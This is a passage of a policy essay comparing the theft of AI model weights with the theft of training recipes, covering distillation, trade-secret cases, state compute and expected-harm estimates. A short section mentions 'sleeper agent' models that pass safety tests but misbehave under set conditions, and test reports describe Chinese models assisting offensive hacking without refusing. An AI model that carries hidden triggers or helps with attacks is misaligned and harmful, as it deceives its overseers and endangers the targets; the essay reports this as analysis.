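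The thief would also struggle to match the owner's prices. A server that rents for $1,050 a day costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If the owner keeps its servers 80 per cent busy and the thief manages 20 per cent, each answer costs the thief four times as much. Banerjee allows that a thief could compete with an unreleased model that offers more for its price than anything on sale, at least until the owner releases its own best model, which corporate bureaucracy might delay.

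Even a successful service would not stay profitable for long. Free models are about three months behind on general tests, so the stolen model would lose most of its commercial value long before a lawsuit or prosecution ended.

### Keeping the model in-house

Even without selling the stolen model, a competitor can study it, use it internally, or train its own model on the outputs. Its engineers could run any input through the stolen model, examine its internal activations, and compare it with their own system to look for weaknesses in theirs. They would understand what they found better than most other thieves would.

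Stolen weights are worth less to a competitor for internal work, such as writing software, if the model is already on sale, because it could usually buy access. The theft would mainly save it the owner's profit margin. The competitor would also avoid the owner's monitoring and any ban on customers in its country. An unreleased model that speeds up research would be worth far more, especially to a company with enough chips to run thousands of copies.

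Stolen weights are also more useful than a paid account to a competitor that wants to train its own model on another model's output. A commercial service typically returns only the finished text, and some developers hide much of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Someone with the weights can record all of that reasoning and the probability of every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone, so the competitor's model can learn more from each example.

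All of these uses require the competitor's staff to keep a secret. Engineers have to install the file, write software for it and explain to colleagues where the new training data came from. Any of them could later talk to a journalist, a prosecutor or a new employer. Banerjee also points out that the victim would probably tighten its security after a theft, so the thief may be unable to repeat it. A competitor that depends on a stolen model would then fall behind again as the owner releases better ones.

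### What a recipe offers instead

A small improvement in a training method can be worth a great deal to a company that trains large models. A method that cuts compute by 5 per cent saves $70 million on a run costing $1.4 billion, but only $5,000 on a run costing $100,000. Competitors that haven't already discovered such minor tricks can therefore profit from stealing them, even though no criminal or terrorist would bother to.

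A stolen training method also leaves little trace in the product. Customers see a model that is somewhat better or cheaper than the last one, which is what they expect of every new model. A competitor can rewrite the stolen code, combine the idea with its own methods and, if asked, claim that its own researchers developed it.

Departing employees can take much of a training recipe to a competitor without copying any files. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise companies to make departing staff certify that they have returned confidential material, and to ask new staff to confirm that they have brought none. These checks can address material on a laptop or in a cloud account. But a researcher who remembers that an approach failed at large scale can save a new employer an expensive experiment by advising against it.

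Counihan and colleagues, who are lawyers, say that stolen AI secrets can give a competitor an advantage that might otherwise take years and billions of dollars to reproduce. That is plausible for a complete recipe, but not for most single methods. They also leave out how much a competitor can learn by hiring. An experienced recruit brings the main ideas legally, so theft mostly adds what people cannot remember, such as tens of thousands of lines of code, exact settings and full experimental records.

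### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

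The documents described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The software is part of the training recipe. The chip designs fall outside RAND's definition of a recipe, but a competitor would value them for similar reasons.

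While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

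In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his view that Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

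The prosecutors proved that Ding took the documents and planned a business around them, but not that the business gained anything. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that his lawyers cited an earlier finding by the judge that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. This fits the view that recipes are worth little to anyone who lacks the organisation to carry them out. But this is only one failed start-up, and Ding was arrested about two months after leaving Google. An established company with its own chip designers might have learned much more from the same documents.

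The US government has since punished his backers as well. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups, and three related investment entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

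### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

OpenAI, the alleged beneficiary in its dispute with Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more capable competitor and could have used almost any recipe that xAI had. In July 2025 OpenAI offered a job to Xuechen Li, a senior engineer at xAI. xAI then sued Li and accused him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li said that the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that he was under criminal investigation.

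On 2 September 2025, the court barred Li from working for OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The order was provisional and did not settle whether he had stolen anything. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI's suit against him was still under way in June 2026.

Later in September, xAI sued OpenAI too. It said eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer. The alleged secrets included much of what a competitor might want from a recipe, such as the source code of xAI's model Grok, its training and fine-tuning methods, and its designs for running models on large groups of chips. xAI also accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to a personal device before joining OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he had deleted the material before starting work there.

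Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. According to Beck Reed Riden, she found that xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. Under California law, a company is not liable merely because its new employee has a rival's secrets or seems likely to use them. Schrager writes in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* that Lin also saw no evidence that the former employees had used the secrets in their work at OpenAI.

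xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, and that it wanted what Li knew about them. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI's lawyers said the company did not "need or want anyone's trade secrets". xAI appealed, and in August it argued that the ruling gave "a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability", according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

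Lin ruled on the complaint before any trial, finding xAI's allegations too thin to support a claim against OpenAI. Her decision does not establish what Li took or what anyone at OpenAI learned. The order that kept Li out of OpenAI also weakened xAI's case, because he never worked there and so could hardly have used the stolen code in his job.

### The difficulty of proving use

Beck Reed Riden argues that use is unusually hard to prove in AI, partly because developers cannot fully explain how their own models work. That overstates the importance of the model's inner workings, because a court that obtained a company's training code and internal messages could look for copied passages without understanding the model's weights. Getting those records is harder, since a plaintiff normally has to present a plausible case before it can demand them. If the employee passed on an idea in conversation,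 there may be no copied passage to find.

A competitor can still reveal its theft by progressing too quickly. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive of copying its code and founding a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the middle of the roof's front edge, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. In 2019 a court found this evidence persuasive enough to issue a preliminary injunction.

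Leading AI laboratories, which are best able to use a stolen recipe, would be harder to catch that way. They already have large research teams and release better models every few months, so one more improvement would look normal. AllRide, by contrast, was a new company with no history that could explain its progress.

No one in these cases is alleged to have taken a leading language model's weights. This is some evidence that insiders and competitors find recipes more attractive, but ease of access may explain part of it. Engineers handle code and documents every day, whereas a terabyte file is harder to remove. Someone changing jobs also gains more by bringing useful knowledge than by bringing a former employer's model, which the new employer could not openly use.

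### Distillation as a third route

A competitor can distill a stronger model without stealing its weights or training recipe. The competitor sends the model a large set of questions and tasks, records the answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $25,000. Retraining a very large open-weight model on that much text would add $400 to $23,000 at the rates used earlier. A serious campaign might collect 100 times as much text, but $2.5 million for the answers would still be a small expense for a company that trains leading models. The company would also need people to choose good questions and enough accounts to avoid attracting attention.

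The NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in their September 2026 advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The White House has made a similar accusation against China and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

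Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

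Both sides have reasons to favour their own account. American officials are arguing for stronger action against distillation, and people close to the Chinese companies would naturally rather credit the companies' engineers. Either account could explain the steady gap of three or four months between open-weight and closed models. Companies that relied on copying would trail by roughly the time it takes to collect answers and train on them, and companies that quickly worked out their rivals' methods for themselves would trail by about as long.

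The Chinese developers' use of compute gives some support to the view that several factors matter. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if their models' abilities came mostly from copied answers. Distillation also requires a capable model to train, which the company has to build or download. But two companies' compute budgets cannot show how much the others depend on distillation, and a developer could do extensive research and still get its most valuable training examples from Claude or GPT.

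Distillation reduces the value of stolen weights more than the value of a stolen recipe. A competitor can get many of a released model's abilities by training on answers collected through ordinary accounts, at the risk of a ban or a dispute over terms of service. It cannot learn from those answers how to train the next model more cheaply, how to keep thousands of chips working together, or which experiments failed. To find out, it has to do its own research, hire new staff or steal the information.

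The popularity of distillation is weaker evidence of what competitors would prefer if every route were equally easy. They may use it because it is cheap and available, even if they would rather have the weights. Investigators can also detect distillation more easily, since the developer keeps records of the requests, while a well-handled recipe theft might never become public. Six accusations of distillation therefore don't show that recipe theft is rarer.

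If developers block suspicious accounts, hide more of their models' reasoning or keep their best models for internal use, distillation will yield less and rivals will have more reason to steal weights. A rival could then use the stolen model as a better teacher for its own model, and sell only its own.

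## What do states gain from each?

A state that is good at stealing weights and recipes may still have little use for them. North Korea has skilled hackers but no known developer of leading models. China also has skilled hackers, as well as strong AI companies and more AI chips than any country except the United States. A state with chips and developers can use both weights and recipes, but one with few chips can only run a stolen model on a small scale and can do little with a recipe for training a large one.

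### Chips by country

About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, which makes different chips comparable but ignores their memory and software. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. The smuggling figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as American rules generally allow.

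At that time, the American developer xAI alone had about as much compute as the smugglers had delivered. The largest data centres also differ widely in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would therefore have nearly 1.2 million, more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025.

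Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights while a chip works on them. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

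U.S. export decisions could change China's total compute much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In November the United States said it would tighten its export limits further.

No comparable figures seem to be public for Russia, Iran or North Korea. Russia has stopped publishing its customs totals, and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026) warns that unofficial records have been incomplete since 2023. TrendForce's *Intel and AMD Imports to Russia Plunge 90%* (2025) reports that Russia imported about 37,000 processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023. But these are ordinary processors, and Russian firms say that chips still get through. Countries other than the United States and China hold about 18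 per cent of the world's AI compute between them. That group includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the shares held by Russia, Iran and North Korea are probably tiny.

### How many copies a state can run

The number of AI agents that a state can run on a stolen model is roughly

N = sC/k

where C is the number of chips the state has, s is the share it can spare, and k is the number of chips that each agent keeps busy. At the cost of AISI's hacking tests, k is about one H100 for an agent that works all day. If China spared a tenth of its two million H100-equivalents, it could run something like 200,000 agents. A state with 1,000 chips could run about 1,000, and only by using every chip it had.

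China would probably get fewer agents than this from its own chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and a thief would have to adapt a model built for American hardware. A state can also try to lower k. If its hackers stole the developer's methods for running the model as well as the weights, and those methods halved k, the same chips would support twice as many agents. These methods may be the most useful part of the recipe for a state short of chips.

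### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for fearing theft by states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought China would gain little from stealing the weights of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, without its training recipe.

He considered recipes more urgent. By his estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.2-fold each year. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth a computer 10 times as large, and a four-year lead one 100 times as large. Export controls, by comparison, raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. He also expected developers to run short of text to train on. A country without the next generation of methods, such as new forms of reinforcement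 learning, would then be stuck however many chips it had.

Weights would become decisive once a model could do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner feared that China could steal such a model, use copies of it to build a better one, and eliminate the American lead even if China had been far behind.

### GPT-4 without its recipe

He was largely right about GPT-4. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14, so China would soon have had its own equivalent of anything it stole.

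An army may have a use for an old model, though. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army's Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely inside military networks. If they had had GPT-3.5's weights, they could have run GPT-3.5 itself on those networks.

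### What China's missing methods are worth

Evidence from 2026 gives less support to the claim that secrets are equivalent to a computer 10 to 100 times as large. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

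Other measures make the gap look smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of less than 3 per cent in March on Arena, where people compare models' answers. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

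A lag in months can be converted into a rough amount of compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute, which combines the two, grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A seven-month lag then corresponds to a factor of between 4.3 (12^(7/12)) and 4.9 (15^(7/12)). If methods improve tenfold a year instead, the factor is between 8.6 and 9.8. These factors cover the whole gap, including the part that comes from China's shortage of chips, so on this measure the methods China lacks are worth less than a tenfold increase in compute.

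The calculation could understate what a thief would find, because it uses released models and American laboratories may have much better methods in development. Distillation can also give a Chinese model some of its teacher's abilities without the recipe behind them, so the gap in methods may be wider than the gap in performance. Some methods also save more compute at larger scale, so China could gain more from them than its present models suggest if it had the chips to train larger models.

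Aschenbrenner might also reply that the gap is small because the secrets have leaked. In June 2024 he predicted that crucial breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. There is little public evidence either way, and a successful spy would leave little for outsiders to find. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how it designs its models, but AI Frontiers says the intruder had no known ties to a foreign government.

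Reasoning models are a better test of his prediction because they use the kind of new method he had in mind. OpenAI previewed its first one, o1, in September 2024 and did not publish the training recipe. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model. R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's recipe was valuable, but keeping it secret did not put the company years ahead.

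### DeepSeek and the value of good engineers

DeepSeek's record shows that good methods can make up for some missing hardware, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek stole those methods. TIME treats R1 as an example of what a talented team can do with limited resources. Those resources were limited only in relative terms, since DeepSeek spent heavily on hardware. TIME also cites a Stanford analysis that found that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work.

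The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that some people claim DeepSeek trained its V3 model on ChatGPT's answers, which would be distillation rather than the theft of a recipe. Distillation has helped some Chinese researchers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries another Reuters review, describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

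A team as good as DeepSeek's could put a stolen recipe to use quickly. It also discovers many methods itself, so a theft would more often save it time than give it a method it could never have found. But it can't invent more chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. There are signs of progress with domestic chips. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

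### Stealing a model that does AI research

Aschenbrenner's fear about automated research has become less hypothetical. CFR suggests that the American lead in AI may be widening because US companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. A state that stole a model capable of this would gain a way to speed up its own AI research as well as a product.

He wrote that China could start using it "immediately", which overlooks the chips China would need to run the agents and their experiments. Even if stolen weights made Chinese researchers as productive as American ones, the side with more chips could test more ideas. The developer would also keep improving the original. Still, the theft could remove most of a lead that rested on having the better model.

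The number of chips that one project controls matters more than the national total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. If the Chinese government had gathered a third of the country's chips into one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had about as much compute as xAI. China could therefore run automated research on a serious scale, though its companies would have less compute for other work.

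In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in early 2027 and uses them to speed up its own research. Dean (2025) explains the reasoning behind the theft in *Security Forecast*. He assumes that China stays about six months behind the best unreleased American models until the theft, and that it starts merging its AI companies into a single national project in mid-2026. He also assumes that OpenBrain can keep out criminal syndicates by then but not a determined state, and that learning to keep out such a state takes about a year of top-priority work with the government. He drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals and describes many of the predictions as highly uncertain.

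Dean expects recipes, which are far smaller files than the weights, to leak much earlier. He suggests a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights. He also estimates that about 2,000 employees have access to the leading American company's most valuable recent methods in 2026, and that up to 1 per cent of such people are spies or under coercion, which would be up to 20 people. Despite these leaks, China remains six months behind in his forecast, and narrows the gap substantially only when it takes the weights. If he is right, stolen recipes help China avoid falling further behind.

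By late 2026, the assumption of a six-month lag looked reasonable, although outsiders can measure only released models. Chinese developers showed little sign of merging. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and developers were still releasing rival models. Chan told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If he is right, they would have less reason to risk a major theft to win a race in automated research. Aschenbrenner had also doubted that China's leaders took the idea seriously yet, but expected them to change their minds.

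Dean and his colleagues expected China to be short of chips. According to a comment defending their forecast under the post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones, and Huawei's system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy. Multiplying those figures gives the American side eight to ten times as much new compute, which is close to the sevenfold difference in Epoch AI's national shares.

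### Military, intelligence and surveillance uses

Armies and spy agencies want models they can run on their own machines, since they cannot send secrets to a foreign company. Stolen weights would meet that need, but open-weight models already meet it. The Chinese military uses American open-weight models, according to The Cipher Brief, and Axios points out that governments can adapt and run Kimi K3 themselves.

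Much of the work that Reuters found needs only a small model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that monitors social media. A team at the military's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that the drones could navigate and help select targets after losing contact with their operators. A leading model could help train systems like these, but it is far too big to run on a drone.

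Mass surveillance is also limited by how many copies of the model a state can run. Using a leading model to read every citizen's messages would take an enormous number of chips, so the state would do better to use a small model for most messages and save the stolen one for those that looked important.

Removing safeguards is not a strong reason for theft either. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing software attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

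Stolen weights would add more in hacking ability. Across 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the power to run any code on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores are close to what a thief would get.

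The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A rival that distills a closed model gets few examples of attack code if filters block it, but the model's weights still contain the ability to write it. This explanation is a conjecture, and it predates the stronger GLM-5.3.

Stealing an unreleased model would give a state a longer lead than stealing a released one. A copy taken as soon as training ended would save China the usual lag of about seven months, plus the time the developer would have spent testing the model before release. An intelligence agency could use that period to find unknown flaws in foreign software and keep them for years, while a criminal gang would be under more pressure to make money from them. The agency might not need the weights if it could get access to the model. In July 2025 a US government employee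 accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers.

A state that used a stolen model in a weapon or a spy agency would risk sabotage. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests and misbehave only under specific conditions. A developer could hide such behaviour in weights it expected someone to steal, although AI Frontiers and The Cipher Brief both present it as a danger to the United States. An army might accept that risk in a model that summarises reports but not in one that chooses targets.

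### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Aschenbrenner also warned that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal advanced AI. The number of chips they can obtain secretly largely determines what they could do with it. Two smuggling cases in Epoch AI's records imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100, and black-market buyers may pay up to twice as much. The costs in the table leave out buildings, power and staff.

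| Purpose | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 1 TB model | 16 | $0.4 million to $0.8 million |
| A thousand busy agents | About 1,000 | $25 million to $50 million |
| A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 2,900 | $73 million to $145 million |
| A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | $725 million to $1.45 billion |

Any of the three states could afford to run a single copy of a stolen model. Epoch AI describes sellers in China offering dozens of restricted chips a month, and *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* notes that microchips are easy to smuggle because they are small. Buying a thousand chips unnoticed would be harder but not impossible, since one seller in China described a single order for 2,000.

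Recipes for large models are less worth stealing. Russia could probably pay for 2,900 chips, and it has its own AI developers, such as Sberbank and Yandex. If a stolen recipe cut the compute needed tenfold, Russia could get the results of a 10^26 FLOP training run with only 10^25 FLOP. But the resulting model might be no better than one it could download from China for free. Post-training methods would be more useful to Russia, because its engineers could apply them to the Chinese model.

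North Korea has perhaps the clearest use for stolen weights. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the government, and a few hundred AI agents running an unreleased model could help them find new ways to break into systems before defenders had a comparable model. Russia and Iran could use the same head start for spying or sabotage.

These countries could also trade what they steal. A recipe that North Korea cannot use might be very valuable to a Chinese developer, and North Korea could ask for chips or computing time in a Chinese data centre in return.

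## Does stolen knowledge raise only competitive risk, and do stolen weights raise only misuse risk?

Stolen weights raise competitive risk as well as misuse risk, because competitors and states could use them to catch up. The comparison of attackers so far suggests that recipe theft is only a business problem. It is harder to say whether a stolen recipe could also contribute to a catastrophe, because the thief would rarely be the person who caused it.

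### A simple model of added risk

One way to compare thefts is to multiply four quantities:

R = p × u × d × H

Here p is the chance that an attacker obtains the asset, u is the chance that the attacker can then use it, d is the increase in the chance of harm over what the attacker could do without it, and H is the size of the harm. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A group skilled enough to steal a model is more likely to be able to run it, so u should describe only groups that have managed the theft.

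Researchers already model AI misuse in a similar way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds each scenario from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm a successful attack does. A related paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), has experts estimate these factors, then draws random samples from their estimates to find the range of possible total harm. Both compare attackers who use AI with attackers who use little or none. Measuring a theft against little or no AI use would exaggerate its effect, since a thief who fails can still download a free model.

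All the inputs below are invented. A catastrophe means a million deaths, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, for a total of $10 trillion. Using dollars allows a rough comparison with commercial losses. Losing its lead costs a developer $20 billion.

Terrorist group, weights: 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $160 million

Terrorist group, recipe: 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $100,000

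Well-equipped rival, weights: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 billion = $90 million

Well-equipped rival, recipe: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 billion = $540 million

In the first line, the terrorist group has a 2 per cent chance of getting the weights and, if it gets them, an 80 per cent chance of running them. The model then raises the group's chance of causing the catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. With these inputs, stolen weights mainly raise misuse risk and stolen recipes mainly raise competitive risk. For the rival, recipes matter six times as much as weights, and its theft of recipes has the highest expected harm in the table. Weights matter far more than recipes for the terrorists.

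That ranking depends heavily on d for the terrorist group. If the model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100, the expected cost of the group's weight theft rises to $1.6 billion, about three times that of the rival's recipe theft. The ranking reverses at about 1 in 300. The laboratory trials described earlier are not precise enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, so two careful people could agree about every experiment and still rank the thefts differently. If a free model is just as good as the stolen one, d is zero and the group's theft adds no risk.

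The ranking also depends on whose losses count. When a developer loses $20 billion of business to a rival, the rival and its customers gain much of it. A public official might therefore use a much smaller H for the rival, which would put the terrorists' weight theft first even with the original inputs.

Some evidence about p comes from a December Financial Times report, which Faisal (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels for protecting weights. A company at that level can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers. A realistic p would therefore be many times higher for a capable state than for a terrorist group.

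The table applies the same reasoning to all the attackers, without numbers.

| Attacker | Stolen weights | Stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Misuse, mainly hacking, until free models catch up | Little direct risk; they may sell it to a rival |
| Terrorist groups | Misuse, with a small and very uncertain chance of mass deaths | Almost none, except from cheap methods that improve a free model |
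| Commercial competitors | Competitive; also misuse if they publish a model trained on the stolen one | Competitive; also misuse if they publish the model they build |
| States with many chips | Both, through hacking and faster AI research | Mainly competitive; also misuse if their companies publish |
| States with few chips | Misuse, mainly hacking and spying; they may also lose or pass on the file | Little direct risk; they may trade it for chips |

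The division between competitive risk from stolen knowledge and misuse risk from stolen weights fits the entries for criminals and terrorists fairly well, but not the other entries, because what a thief does after the theft can lead to harm.

### A rival publishes the model it builds

A competitor that trains a model with a stolen recipe might publish the weights. A terrorist group would then not need to steal anything, and its chance of obtaining the model would rise from 2 per cent to 100 per cent.

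With the same invented inputs, the rival has a 27 per cent chance of stealing the recipe and using it successfully. If it then publishes half the time, the chance of a published model is 13.5 per cent. Assume that the stolen weights would have given the terrorists a six-month head start over free models, and that the rival's release makes a comparable free model available only one month sooner. The added chance of a catastrophe is then a sixth as large:

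0.135 × 0.8 × (0.001 ÷ 6) × $10 trillion = $180 million

This is slightly more than the $160 million from the group's own theft, even though the recipe brought the free model's release forward by only a month. The calculation also counts only one group, but anyone could download the published model.

This can happen only if the recipe produces a more dangerous model than those already available for free and the rival is willing to give the model away. Many rivals would not be, because a company that makes its money by selling access to its best model has little reason to publish it. A recipe that passes from one closed American developer to another therefore adds much less misuse risk than one that reaches a company that regularly releases its models openly.

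Nobody has publicly traced an open-weight model to a stolen recipe. The nearest example is distillation, which copies only a model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights in July.

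The advisory says Z.ai, too, had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but they do not show how good the models would have been without it. Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 months before GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

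Copying answers passed on only some of the dangerous ability. When UK AISI and CAISI set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected targets.

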